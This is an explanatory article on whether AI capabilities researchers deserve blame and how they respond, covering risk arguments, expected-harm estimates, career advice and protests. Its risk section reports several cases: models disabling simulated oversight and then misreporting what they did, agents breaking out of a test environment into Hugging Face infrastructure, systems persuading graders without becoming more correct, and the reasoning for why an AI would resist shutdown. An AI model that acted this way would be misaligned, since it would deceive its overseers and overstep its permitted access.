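# Moral blame for AI capabilities research and how researchers respond to it

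## What capabilities research is and what its critics say its researchers are responsible for

Moral blame for AI capabilities research is the practice of holding individual scientists and engineers responsible for the dangers of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Critics mostly fear that advanced AI could escape human control or cause some other catastrophe, and they conclude that anyone who helps build it shares in the wrong. Some critics say this privately as career advice, while others protest outside company offices or publish appeals to resign. Some researchers reject the message, which raises the question of whether the blame turned them against the arguments about danger or only against the blame and the people who voiced it.

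### Capabilities, safety and the frontier

Capabilities research aims directly to make AI systems able to do more. Much of it concerns pretraining, the long and expensive stage of building a chatbot in which a model learns its basic abilities from a vast amount of data. For example, an engineer might work out how to pretrain on twice as much text, so that next year's chatbot can write a whole program when this year's can write only a page of one. Jacob Coxon described his three years at OpenAI and Anthropic as "pretraining research" in posts that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprinted.

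Safety research aims to keep AI systems doing what people intend and to prevent them from causing serious harm. One example is writing a test to catch models that score below their ability when told in the prompt that a high score will lead to restrictions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the field's purpose as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". A programmer who builds a hospital's booking assistant on a model that somebody else trained is doing neither capabilities nor safety research, because they are using AI rather than advancing it.

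Frontier companies, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models of their day. They employ both capabilities and safety researchers, and people move between the two groups. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), in late 2026 Anthropic transferred dozens of engineers from expanding its models' capabilities to teams for safety, monitoring and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving.

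In practice, safety research and capabilities research overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the sort they prefer. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes the method as helping to control models but also, arguably, speeding up the whole field, since a system that does what people want is a more useful product. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety tests with general ability across dozens of models and found that scores on many of the tests rise and fall with general ability and with the computing power used in training. It proposed that only goals that can be measured separately from general gains in ability should count as safety research.

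A definition by aim handles some cases differently. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *defining alignment research* imagined a researcher who designs a training run for a new frontier model so that people can study it and make AI safer. The commenter bet that some of the staff who build Anthropic's largest models see their work that way. The direct aim of such a run is still a more capable model, so it is capabilities research, though the researcher may well feel that the label is unfair.

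### The risk arguments

The risk arguments start from the claim that an AI system may not pursue what its designers intended. Developers train modern systems by rewarding good results rather than writing out goals, and the behaviour that earns the reward may differ from the behaviour they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes how researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from human graders made AI systems better at convincing the graders without making the systems' answers any more correct. Greater intelligence would not obviously fix this, because a machine could understand what people want and still not do it, as Bengio points out in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*.

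The next step in the argument is that a capable system has a reason to avoid shutdown, almost whatever its goal. This doesn't require feelings or a wish to live. A program that plans toward a goal compares plans by how well each serves that goal, and plans in which it gets switched off usually serve it badly. If the goal is wrong and people try to switch the program off, a plan that deceives or stops them will score better than one that lets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

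Those were staged tests, and the report concluded in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a real loss of control. In July, OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in a testing environment and got into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later called such incidents early warning shots, according to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

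By the end of 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly treating the risk arguments as serious, at some sacrifice to themselves. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had delayed pretraining a new model by at least six weeks, and that hours later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned of AI "beyond our control". In September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

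### Harm, responsibility and blame

If the risk arguments are right, a natural charge is that anyone who does capabilities work, or who works at a frontier company in any role, is morally responsible for the harm this work could cause. People who make this charge may mean claims of very different strength, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

The mildest criticism is that capabilities research does harm, chiefly by shortening the time left to make AI safe. This criticism is only about the effects of the work, so a forecaster could in principle confirm or refute it without knowing anything about the researchers, their motives or what they understood.

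A stronger claim is that the people who do capabilities research share responsibility for its results. Thousands of people contribute to a frontier model, and hardly any of them could alone have caused what it later does, so this has to be a claim about taking part. 80,000 Hours warns readers that a frontier AI company could produce a system that causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, and adds, "If you work there, you might contribute to that." It also says in its guide that someone who believes a job is harmful has a common-sense moral case for not taking it, even if another person would do the same work. On this view, researchers can be responsible even if their own work makes no difference to the outcome.

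A still stronger claim is that the person is blameworthy, so that rebuke or resentment would be fair. Contributing to a harm is not enough for blame. A geologist who found oil fields in the 1920s contributed to global warming, but few people would blame her, because she could hardly have known. Blame normally requires that the person knew of the danger or ought to have known, had a real alternative, and lacked a good enough justification. A critic can therefore consistently tell an AI researcher that her work is dangerous and that she is partly responsible for the danger, but that she weighed the evidence honestly and is not at fault for reaching the wrong conclusion. Whether an honest error excuses her depends on how much care she took, and critics and good-faith researchers would have to argue mostly about that.

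Published versions of the charge tend to shift between these claims. In *Request*, an appeal to people in the field to stop, Nate Soares (2023) calls pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and a contribution to the expected destruction of everything he loves. Although that sounds like blame, he addresses it only to people who advance capabilities "directly and purposefully", and exempts safety researchers whose work does so as a side effect that they regret. He acknowledges that the exempted researchers may also bring the danger closer, and says he would make some of their trade-offs differently. Soares therefore chooses whom to ask to stop by their purpose, even though both groups can cause the same kind of harm.

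One reader objected that the exemption would excuse everyone, since nobody who read the post would think himself the villain and everybody would describe the harm from his own work as a regretted side effect. Soares had already conceded that some people would rationalise in this way. Another reader answered, more convincingly, that many people regard faster progress in AI as a benefit and so see no harm to regret. A further comment argued that holding AI back is the antisocial act, because it prolongs misery that the technology could relieve.

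*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is harsher in tone. It says that frontier capabilities research "accelerates the extinction of humanity" and that signing up for it is, as a strong default, "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". "Mistake" is an odd word for an accusation, but the post is blunt advice to people who have not yet taken a job. An engineer who took the job three years ago will read the same sentence as a judgment of her. Much of the blame in this dispute probably reaches researchers this way, through words meant for someone else.

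People can also blame researchers without stating any claim against them. In an essay released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a world in which oil companies and Greenpeace belonged to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety and AI capabilities people live this way. He then set out an argument for following the example of environmental activists, short of anything violent or illegal, which might mean that you "glare a little at your friend" who goes into capabilities research. A glare is a very mild form of blame, but it is directed at the researcher personally and gives her no argument to examine.

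Critics differ over which workers they blame as well as how harshly. Soares blames people who directly advance the frontier. One reader, answering a job-seeker under his post, recommended work on applications of existing AI but warned against even routine programming for a company that advances capabilities. 80,000 Hours also advises most readers against sales, marketing and personnel jobs at frontier companies, unless they have unusual trust in the leadership, but it says safety and security jobs there may be among the best anyone could take. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* nearly eliminates that exception, on the ground that most safety work inside the companies "enables or excuses" the building of larger models.

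### What a blamed researcher can reject

Suppose a friend tells an engineer at a frontier AI company over dinner that her job puts everyone's life at risk and that she ought to be ashamed of it. She leaves angry. Her anger could reflect several quite different states of mind.

A capabilities researcher may grant that AI could be catastrophic but deny that she is at fault, perhaps because she thinks her company is more careful than its rivals. This position is coherent and may be common. Amodei warns of catastrophe while running a frontier company. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The report is second-hand and gives no count. The employees it describes accept much of the case for danger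 but have not so far concluded that they must leave.

She may instead reject the people who blame her. She now finds her friend self-righteous, stops answering his messages and avoids gatherings where she would meet others like him. Her opinion of AI may not have changed at all, since people often keep believing things they first heard from someone they can't stand.

Or she may reject the risk arguments, deciding that systems will do broadly what their designers intend, or that operators will always be able to switch them off. Only this kind of change can be hardening, which here means becoming more firmly opposed to the risk arguments because one has been blamed. For example, she may have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent before the dinner. If she is furious afterwards but still says 10 percent, she has not hardened. If she drops to 1 percent, and the conversation gave her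 no new fact about AI, the rebuke is a plausible cause. If she drops to 1 percent after reading a convincing paper on how to monitor AI systems, that is an ordinary change of mind, not hardening. A colleague who was at 1 percent all along has not hardened either, unless the blame made him surer of it or less willing to look at evidence against it.

The distinction matters in practice because the three rejections can sound alike. "Those people are hysterical" might express any of them. A researcher who successfully rejects the blame has answered only the claim that she is at fault. Her work may still be dangerous, and she may still have reason to change it or to support rules that slow it down. A researcher who successfully rejects the risk arguments has answered the claims of harm, shared responsibility and fault together, at least so far as they rest on loss of control. Disbelief is therefore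 the most complete defence available, which is one reason to suspect that blame might push people toward it, though it does not show that this happens.

People also had reasons unrelated to blame for doubting the risk arguments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces the disagreement among experts to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an AI takeover overblown and sees centralised control of AI as the bigger danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, complains that discussions of human extinction often lack quantifiable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*,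 a Romanian summary of a WIRED article. She worries a great deal about AI in nuclear plants.

An objection doesn't reveal why someone holds it, though. An engineer might adopt LeCun's view because she finds it convincing or because it came as a relief after that dinner, and she may not know which. Doubt doesn't always need a social explanation, either. Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, once thought work on preventing the dangers of superhuman machines was premature because he expected such machines to be 20 to 100 years away. He cut his estimate to between 5 and 20 years after ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, and he says he changed his mind because of how fast the technology was advancing.

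## The argument that working on capabilities does harm

The charge against capabilities researchers starts from a claim about effects. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for safety research.
2. Less time for safety research raises the chance of a catastrophe.
3. One researcher's capabilities work speeds up progress.
4. Therefore her work does expected harm.

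Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. An action with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people causes one expected death, even though it will almost certainly kill nobody. The argument therefore works even if a single engineer makes only a tiny difference to the probability of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. 80,000 Hours considers this simple argument "very powerful" and a big reason not to work at a frontier company, though with several caveats.

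### Does faster progress make a catastrophe more likely?

Safety research takes calendar time. If 1,000 people work on safety and dangerous AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2032, they lose 2,000 person-years of work. Governments also lose two years in which they could have passed laws.

Progress today may not take away that much time, however, because it can also change how fast AI improves later. 80,000 Hours describes a possible "hardware overhang", in which the world's stock of computing chips keeps growing while AI methods don't improve. When somebody finds the missing method, they can immediately run it on a huge number of chips, so AI improves abruptly. Safety researchers then get little time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but can't yet do much damage. OpenAI has made a similar argument for developing and releasing AI quickly, although 80,000 Hours thinks Sam Altman's pursuit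 of large new chip ventures undermines it in OpenAI's case.

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of AI companies, objects in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that the supply of chips doesn't grow by itself. The companies bought so many processors that they caused a shortage, and their demand pushes Nvidia and its competitors to make more. Slower AI progress would therefore also mean fewer chips. This seems at least partly right, so the overhang is a reason to lower the estimate of lost time, but not to ignore the loss.

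Many who study the risk arguments think extra time would make people safer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose staff include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040.

Waiting also has dangers, though. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a rough research note from the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, points out that the years just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous. Early AI might make engineered pandemics easier before anyone has built defences against them, and great powers might be more likely to go to war. If superintelligence would end those dangers, each year of delay adds another year of exposure to them. For example, if a year's delay cut the risk of losing control of AI by 1 percentage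 point and added 0.4 points of risk from pandemics and war, the delay would still be worth having. If the figures were reversed, an engineer who hurried AI along would be reducing the total risk.

### The argument in numbers

The following numbers are illustrative, and none has been measured. Suppose each year of an engineer's work at a frontier company brings dangerous AI forward by 2 days, and there is an 80 percent chance that someone equally able would have done the same work if she had turned the job down. Her choice then accounts for only 20 percent of the 2 days, or 0.4 days. If each day lost adds 0.001 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, her choice to work there for a year adds 0.0004 points, or 4 chances in a million. That comes to about 32,000 expected deaths among 8 billion people.

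None of these assumptions is wildly pessimistic. At 0.001 points a day, a year's delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than 0.4 points. The total is large because it covers so many people.

| What changes | Days lost through her choice | Added risk, in percentage points | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.0004 | 32,000 |
| An equal would have done the work with 95% probability | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 8,000 |
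| An equal would have done the work with 50% probability | 1 | 0.001 | 80,000 |
| Her work speeds AI by 10 days a year | 2 | 0.002 | 160,000 |
| Her work speeds AI by 1.5 hours a year | 0.0125 | 0.0000125 | 1,000 |
| Each day lost adds 0.0001 points | 0.4 | 0.00004 | 3,200 |
| Each day lost adds 0.01 points | 0.4 | 0.004 | 320,000 |
| Each day lost *removes* 0.001 points | 0.4 | −0.0004 | 32,000 lives saved |

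Because the numbers are multiplied together, an error in any of them changes the result proportionally. The result is especially sensitive to the chance of replacement when that chance is close to 100 percent. Changing the probability that someone else would have done the work from 95 to 99 percent changes the result fivefold, because the chance that no one else would have done it falls from 5 to 1 percent. Researchers often say that their refusal would make no difference at all, which is exactly true only if the probability of replacement is 100 percent.

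The estimate of 2 days is probably too high for most people. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more person would add a six-thousandth to the field. If 6,000 people contributed equally to a year's progress, each would bring AI forward by about an hour and a half. Two days is more than thirty times that. It might be right for a researcher who finds a much better way of training large models, but it is unlikely to be right for the average employee of a frontier company.

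*A BOTEC estimating the effects of an AI capabilities project* (BOTEC stands for back-of-the-envelope calculation) does this sum for a real project, a tool to automate part of programming that an engineer was building in his or her own time. It estimates that 400 hours of work would shorten the lives of people now alive by about 17 years in total, or 370 hours for every hour worked. Over a full working year, that is some 85 years of life, roughly one human lifetime. The illustrative example above gives a harm more than ten thousand times larger. Part of the gap reflects a real difference, since a small project matters less than a frontier company's main model, but a particular engineer can't use a method that gives such different answers to work out how much harm she is doing.

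One reader complained that the estimate counted only harms, and that anything looks bad if you leave out its benefits. The author answered that the benefits of a coding tool could hardly compare, but then noticed the more serious flaw that if nobody can do much to make advanced AI safer, waiting gains nothing and people might do better to get its benefits sooner. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the BOTEC estimate suggested that the average capabilities project might slow AI down by occupying people who would otherwise work at the frontier, which the author thought plausible. Another reader found it unkind to answer an engineer's polite acknowledgement of the risk with a calculation of how many people the project would kill. The author agreed that sending it to the engineer would have been inappropriate, but said the engineer had never been its intended audience.

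Safe superintelligence could bring very large benefits if it cured most diseases. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence stopped nearly all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, bringing it forward by 0.4 days would save about 68,000 lives, roughly twice the 32,000 expected deaths. The engineer's work would then do net harm only if each day of speedup added more than about 0.002 percentage points of risk.

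The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a much more careful version of this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, and concludes that people now alive should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. But his models consider only the interests of people who already exist. When he introduced the paper on a forum, he said he had left out the perspective of someone who wants to minimise the risk of human extinction. If future generations are counted, even a small increase in that risk is far worse. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, discussing Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead*, called accelerating AI in present circumstances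 "abhorrent".

The weakest premise is that less time raises the chance of a catastrophe. Doubts about how much one engineer matters can reduce the estimated harm almost to zero, but they can't easily turn it into a benefit unless a more reckless person or company would take her place. Doubts about the value of extra time can turn it into a benefit, as the last row of the table shows. Somebody who thinks that loss of control is the main danger and that safety research is making progress still has good reason to believe the premise. But she should be much less confident in it than in the claim that talented people speed up the companies that pay so much to hire them.

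### Appeals to stop and to quit

Soares's *Request* asserts the conclusion of this argument but gives little of the reasoning. He says that advancing the frontier contributes "significantly in expectation" to disaster, but doesn't estimate by how much. He doesn't want AI research to end for good. He believes that people must eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), but that building it before they understand it would kill everyone. In *Request*, he suggests that researchers instead work out why modern AI performs so well, together with others who promise not to use the answers to advance capabilities until they know what they are doing.

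One reader agreed that his exemption for safety researchers offers a handy excuse, but still expected the request to have a substantial effect.

Even a conscientious safety researcher may struggle to tell whether her work does more good than harm. A commenter gave the example of ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A report on GPT-4 described the group's tests, which may have inspired the programmers who made AutoGPT, a program that sets a chatbot to work through a task by itself. The commenter guessed that this brought such tools forward by a few weeks at most, because others were already building them, and that the tests did much more good than harm. Soares answered that his request wasn't about cases like this. Another reader argued that, instead of aiming for delay, people should try to advance alignment, the part of safety research that aims to make AI pursue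 what people intend, faster than capabilities. On that view, a project that shortens the time available by a month but brings a solution two months closer is worth doing.

*Do you work at an AI lab?* is much more personal. It asks employees of Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Meta to resign today. It tells them they are smart enough to see through their employers' "wishful thinking, and self-deceit", and that their conscience will not forgive them in their last moments if they stay. The writer later added a short resignation letter for readers to copy and offered to help them find new work.

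The appeal hardly argues that leaving would help, which was the first thing a reader questioned. He put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50 percent, but thought a resigning employee's replacement would probably be almost as good at capabilities work and care far less about the danger. He wanted worried employees to stay until enough of them could press their managers to pause. The writer proposed a strike instead, and the two discussed whether a union might end up putting salaries ahead of human survival.

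Another reader objected to the tone. Telling people that they already agree with you and are lying to themselves assumes that the right answer is obvious and that they are dishonest, and both assumptions are often false. He compared it to telling an atheist that he secretly knows Jesus is God. This seems the better of the two criticisms, because the accusation insults an engineer who rejects one of the three premises and gives him no reason to reconsider it.

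The Effective Altruism Forum post that calls signing up for frontier work one of the gravest mistakes a person can make also addresses reasons for joining. Some applicants hope to raise the alarm from inside, but the post argues that companies will probably reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and that there may never be a clear moment to use it. Others hope to learn, but the post argues that anyone good enough to be hired can already do high-quality research elsewhere. It advises applicants to go into policy or join independent safety organisations instead.

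Ellen goes further and argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that even safety researchers do harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Ellen says that engineers are making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world faster than safety researchers can find general ways to contain them. Methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies build products, and testing for a dangerous ability can give a colleague the idea of creating it. Managers may reassign safety staff to commercial work, and those who refuse risk their jobs. A visible safety team also helps a company recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

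The claim about containment, if true, counts against most safety research anywhere, so it isn't a special reason to avoid working at the companies. The point about reputation is specific to them and harder to answer, because a safety researcher can do excellent work and still make her employer look more careful than it is. One reader thought the companies would build superintelligence whether or not they employed worried people, so it was better that they did. He would even favour worried people taking capabilities jobs. He argued that engineers may see dangerous developments that a company hides from its safety team, and that managers find it harder to dismiss a frightened engineer than someone whose job is to worry.

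### Front-end work, products and interpretability

The more a job speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI, the more strongly the argument applies to it, and job titles are a poor guide to that. A job-seeker who replied to Soares in *Request* asked about several unclear cases: front-end work at OpenAI, infrastructure at a company somewhat behind the leaders, a hedge fund that invests in AI, and ordinary engineering at Google unrelated to AI.

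80,000 Hours thinks almost all roles at frontier AI companies speed up progress, either directly or by making the company more successful. A front-end engineer adds nothing to what the model can do, but a pleasant website brings in customers, whose money pays for the next model. An infrastructure engineer who keeps thousands of chips running together is closer to the research, since a training run that keeps crashing takes longer. The size of the effect must vary enormously, though, and it would be hard to defend holding a front-end engineer as responsible as the head of pretraining.

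People who build products on someone else's model have a better case. 80,000 Hours says that making models larger, with more chips and data, probably hastens dangerous AI the most, and that applications and adjustments after pretraining matter less. But good products attract investment. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI blogger quoted in *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), rates working on capabilities or funding them directly as "maximally bad", and working on applications as less bad, but more worrying the more promising they are. By that reasoning, a booking assistant for one hospital is close to harmless, while an application that leads a million businesses to buy access to a frontier model might not be.

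Interpretability research, which tries to work out how models work inside, is more disputed. Understanding why a model fails can help people make it safer or more capable. Readers of *Request* cited Hyena Hierarchy, a design that might let models handle much longer texts and that drew on interpretability research, including Anthropic's. Another reader asked for even one major advance that interpretability had decisively influenced, and said it had so far helped safety with almost no downside. Citing a paper doesn't prove that the result depended on it, so Hyena Hierarchy is weak evidence that interpretability advances capabilities, but it does show that capabilities researchers read this work and try to use it.

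### 80,000 Hours and its job board

80,000 Hours' 2023 guide, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, included jobs outside safety and said that "many" roles had a high potential to reduce risk. 80,000 Hours began revising the guide in May 2024 because events of the previous year had made the organization more concerned about frontier companies. The revised version says "some" roles instead of "many".

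As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours recommends avoiding work whose main effects include speeding up progress toward AI that could transform the world, at least until somebody knows how to build it safely. It makes exceptions for jobs that reduce risk by more than they add. It also warns that a job can change someone's beliefs for bad reasons, such as the influence of colleagues, or make leaving too expensive, so it advises people who join to keep friends outside the company, save money and be ready to quit. A more recent 80,000 Hours page, *What should you do next?*, tells people already at frontier companies that they have rare influence that "may disappear soon". Its examples of people using that influence are current OpenAI employees who questioned the company's political activities, and former employees who went into government or founded an independent group.

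For years critics have attacked 80,000 Hours' job board more than its advice. In 2023 Ellen complained to staff that the board described its listings as handpicked to help with the world's most pressing problems, yet included technical support and product engineering jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff removed one listing. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the original guide, replied publicly in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that working at these companies, "even in non-safety roles", could be the best career step for some readers. Ellen doubted that most people who clicked on a job had read the guide, and said it would be better for less talented people to take these jobs than for 80,000 Hours to send the companies talented idealists.

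80,000 Hours says that getting an offer is evidence that you would do the job better than the next candidate. If the job is harmful, the offer is also evidence that you would do more harm than that candidate.

In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) made a narrower complaint. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligence, then gave the team far less and disbanded it. It had also made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company or mention the agreements themselves. Raemon accepted that some people might do good there, but thought they would need a clear plan and a lot of skill, which a public job board couldn't select for.

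The head of the job board answered in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI. He said a listing doesn't endorse the employer, and that the board now included only OpenAI's security jobs and those directly about safety. He reasoned that even a reckless company wants to stop thieves from copying its models, and that the world is safer if the thieves fail. Critics asked how he could tell a real safety job from a capabilities job with a reassuring name. One was about 55 percent confident that a safety role advertised by OpenAI had much to do with preventing an existential catastrophe, and only about 25 percent confident that it would do more good than harm. Another thought 55 percent was too low, because people hired for such work had hardly ever been moved to something else against their will.

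The narrower listings address much of the earlier complaint about product and support jobs, but they leave open whether a good safety researcher makes a careless company more careful or only more respectable. Other advisers also list safety jobs at AI companies. For example, the effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* has advertised a job at OpenAI forecasting catastrophic risks from AI, with a salary of $325,000.

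### Safety researchers who withheld their own work

Some people who accept the argument have applied it to themselves. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation where Soares works, decided to keep most of its new results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* reports that its researchers were guarded even in conversation with people at other safety groups. They feared that their way of thinking would spread through these people to OpenAI and speed up capabilities research. Someone involved later said the researchers had been "overly cautious" given how little evidence they had for this fear, and should have shared more.

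Soares has also encouraged interpretability researchers to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities. Two writers at the research group Convergence Analysis have suggested choosing safer topics or sharing results with only a few people.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that such caution mostly backfires. Researchers who don't talk to one another make slower progress on safety, and companies can't use methods they never hear about. On this view, leaving capabilities work also has a drawback. When AI leaders signed a public statement in 2023 comparing the danger of AI to that of pandemics and nuclear war, newspapers noticed because the signatories had built the technology. If everyone who worried about AI left the field, the remaining experts would agree that there was nothing to worry about, and governments would probably believe them.

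The post's author suggested in the comments that people judge these choices unevenly because acting makes them feel responsible. A researcher who publishes a paper that speeds up AI may blame herself, while one who withholds a useful safety method will probably never learn what harm that did. This bias may well be common, but it doesn't show that any particular decision to withhold research was a mistake.

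One reader defended withholding an idea that is both correct and necessary for building AGI, because someone else will eventually find and publish it. A safety researcher can keep thinking about the idea privately, publish once it is out, and lose little by waiting. The reader decides case by case, publishing some ideas and withholding others, and finds it "super annoying and stressful" never to know whether these decisions are right.

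## Public blame as a tactic, and the protests at AI companies' offices

People worried about AI have argued since at least 2022 about whether to blame capabilities researchers openly. Even someone who is sure that the research does harm may think it unwise to tell the researchers so. Some expect open blame to drive staff away from the companies, or at least to alert the public. Others expect it to make enemies of the people who would have to change course. Protesters have gone ahead at AI companies' offices despite this disagreement.

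### Who would feel the shame

Scott Alexander opposed a campaign of shame in the same 2022 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in which he imagined a friendly "fossil fuel community". He thought such a campaign would do the most damage to the companies most susceptible to shame, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They had safety teams, mixed with safety advocates and took the advocates' arguments seriously. If their leaders had a change of heart, or their employees grumbled and quit, he argued, the lead would pass to companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook and Salesforce.

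Using made-up dates, he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044, and then added China in 2048. He admitted that if the gap were thirty years, safety research might advance so far that even sceptics would use the results.

Alexander also considered researchers outside these companies. Most were students, academics or contributors to open-source projects, and they were neutral or friendly toward safety work. If advocates did all they could to stop AI research, these people might come to see them "the way that Texas oilmen think of environmentalists", as a hostile faction attacking their way of life. Advocates could then recruit fewer researchers, and might also lose what the companies already gave them, such as well-funded safety teams with access to the newest models.

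Alexander predicted that researchers would become hostile toward the people who blame them. He didn't predict that researchers would stop believing AI was dangerous, though an oilman who hates environmentalists may well find it easier to doubt what they tell him about the climate.

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, gave a similar warning during an online debate about pausing AI. He described two possible futures for the AI safety movement. In one, the best young machine-learning researchers go to safety gatherings because people there know the most about the latest models, and when the public demands regulation, plenty of competent people can help write it. In the other, safety comes to resemble the environmental movement, which reaches more people but drives away many who understand the technology. Ngo said this had already begun. People at a safety gathering had called a friend of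 his, a machine-learning researcher, worse than Hitler, and others hesitated to pay for ChatGPT for fear of contributing to the problem.

Ngo also feared that safety advocates would obstruct useful safety research, as some environmentalists have obstructed nuclear power. Remmelt Ellen's case against safety jobs at the companies suggests that this fear had some basis. Ngo said he had exaggerated both futures, and he thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable. One reader replied that people had begun calling for a pause because they now expected dangerous AI sooner. The reader guessed that a movement takes at least five years to go bad in the way Ngo described, which might be too long to matter.

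Ngo's story of the insulted friend shows that some researchers faced extreme blame. He didn't report whether the insult affected the friend's views on AI.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, AI Impacts' reply to Alexander, points out that most environmentalists don't want a future that runs on oil, whereas safety and capabilities researchers mostly want the same future, a technological utopia built with AGI. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make AGI pursue human values. The reply compares safety researchers to engineers who make oil pipelines less likely to spill, and says it would be unsurprising if one of those engineers went on to found a fracking company. If this is right, a capabilities researcher can't easily dismiss a safety researcher's rebuke as hatred of technology, and the rebuke may hurt more because it comes from somebody on her own side.

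### The case for stigma

Katja Grace answered Alexander in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed about ten ways of slowing dangerous AI, most of them quiet. For example, journals could delay the details of risky results, and laboratories could agree in advance when to stop a line of work. But the list also included "public reproof" of researchers and funders who don't agree that they should stop, and agitation to stigmatise risky actions. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should do these things. She mainly wanted people to think about them before ruling them out. Slowing AI became a much more common aim among safety advocates around this time.

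She takes social pressure seriously because it often works without general agreement. Hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, even among people who think them more beautiful than modern ones. A rule about what people may say can survive even when few accept the reasons for it, because anyone who fails to enforce it risks punishment too. Similarly, fairly widespread concern about AI research could shrink the field without persuading any researchers, because it might put off many recruits who don't share the concern. A student could choose another field only because friends would disapprove of this one.

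Grace also objected to the idea that pushing for slower progress would betray friends. She argued that capabilities researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, that many already think there is a serious chance AI will, and that they have no moral right to endanger everyone. If safety advocates fear that the companies will retaliate, she wrote, they should say "we might get punished" instead of talking about betrayal. She worried that if advocates called their own campaign treachery, capabilities researchers would come to see it that way.

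That leaves Alexander's fear that shaming the careful companies would help the careless ones. Grace examined races of this kind with a simple game. Two developers each decide whether to build a powerful AI system, and building costs 1 unit. If only one of them builds, and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If either builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both of them 10 units. She worked through the cases where *p* is 0, 50 and 100 percent, and her payoffs give this general result for the developer choosing the row:

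| | The other developer builds | The other developer refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

If *p* is below 45 percent, a developer does better by building, whether or not the other builds. Above 90 percent, it does better by refraining in either case. In between, each does best by copying the other, so both might race or both might hold back. For example, when *p* is 50 percent, a developer whose rival builds loses 6 units on average by building and 10 by refraining, but neither loses anything if both refrain.

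Grace chose the payoffs for illustration, and real developers also differ in how careful they are. Still, the middle range helps explain why she and Alexander disagree. In that range, shaming only one developer into stopping doesn't change the chance of disaster and leaves that developer worse off, while getting both to stop is best for everyone. Alexander expected shame to reach only conscientious developers, while Grace was thinking of norms and rules that might spread to every developer.

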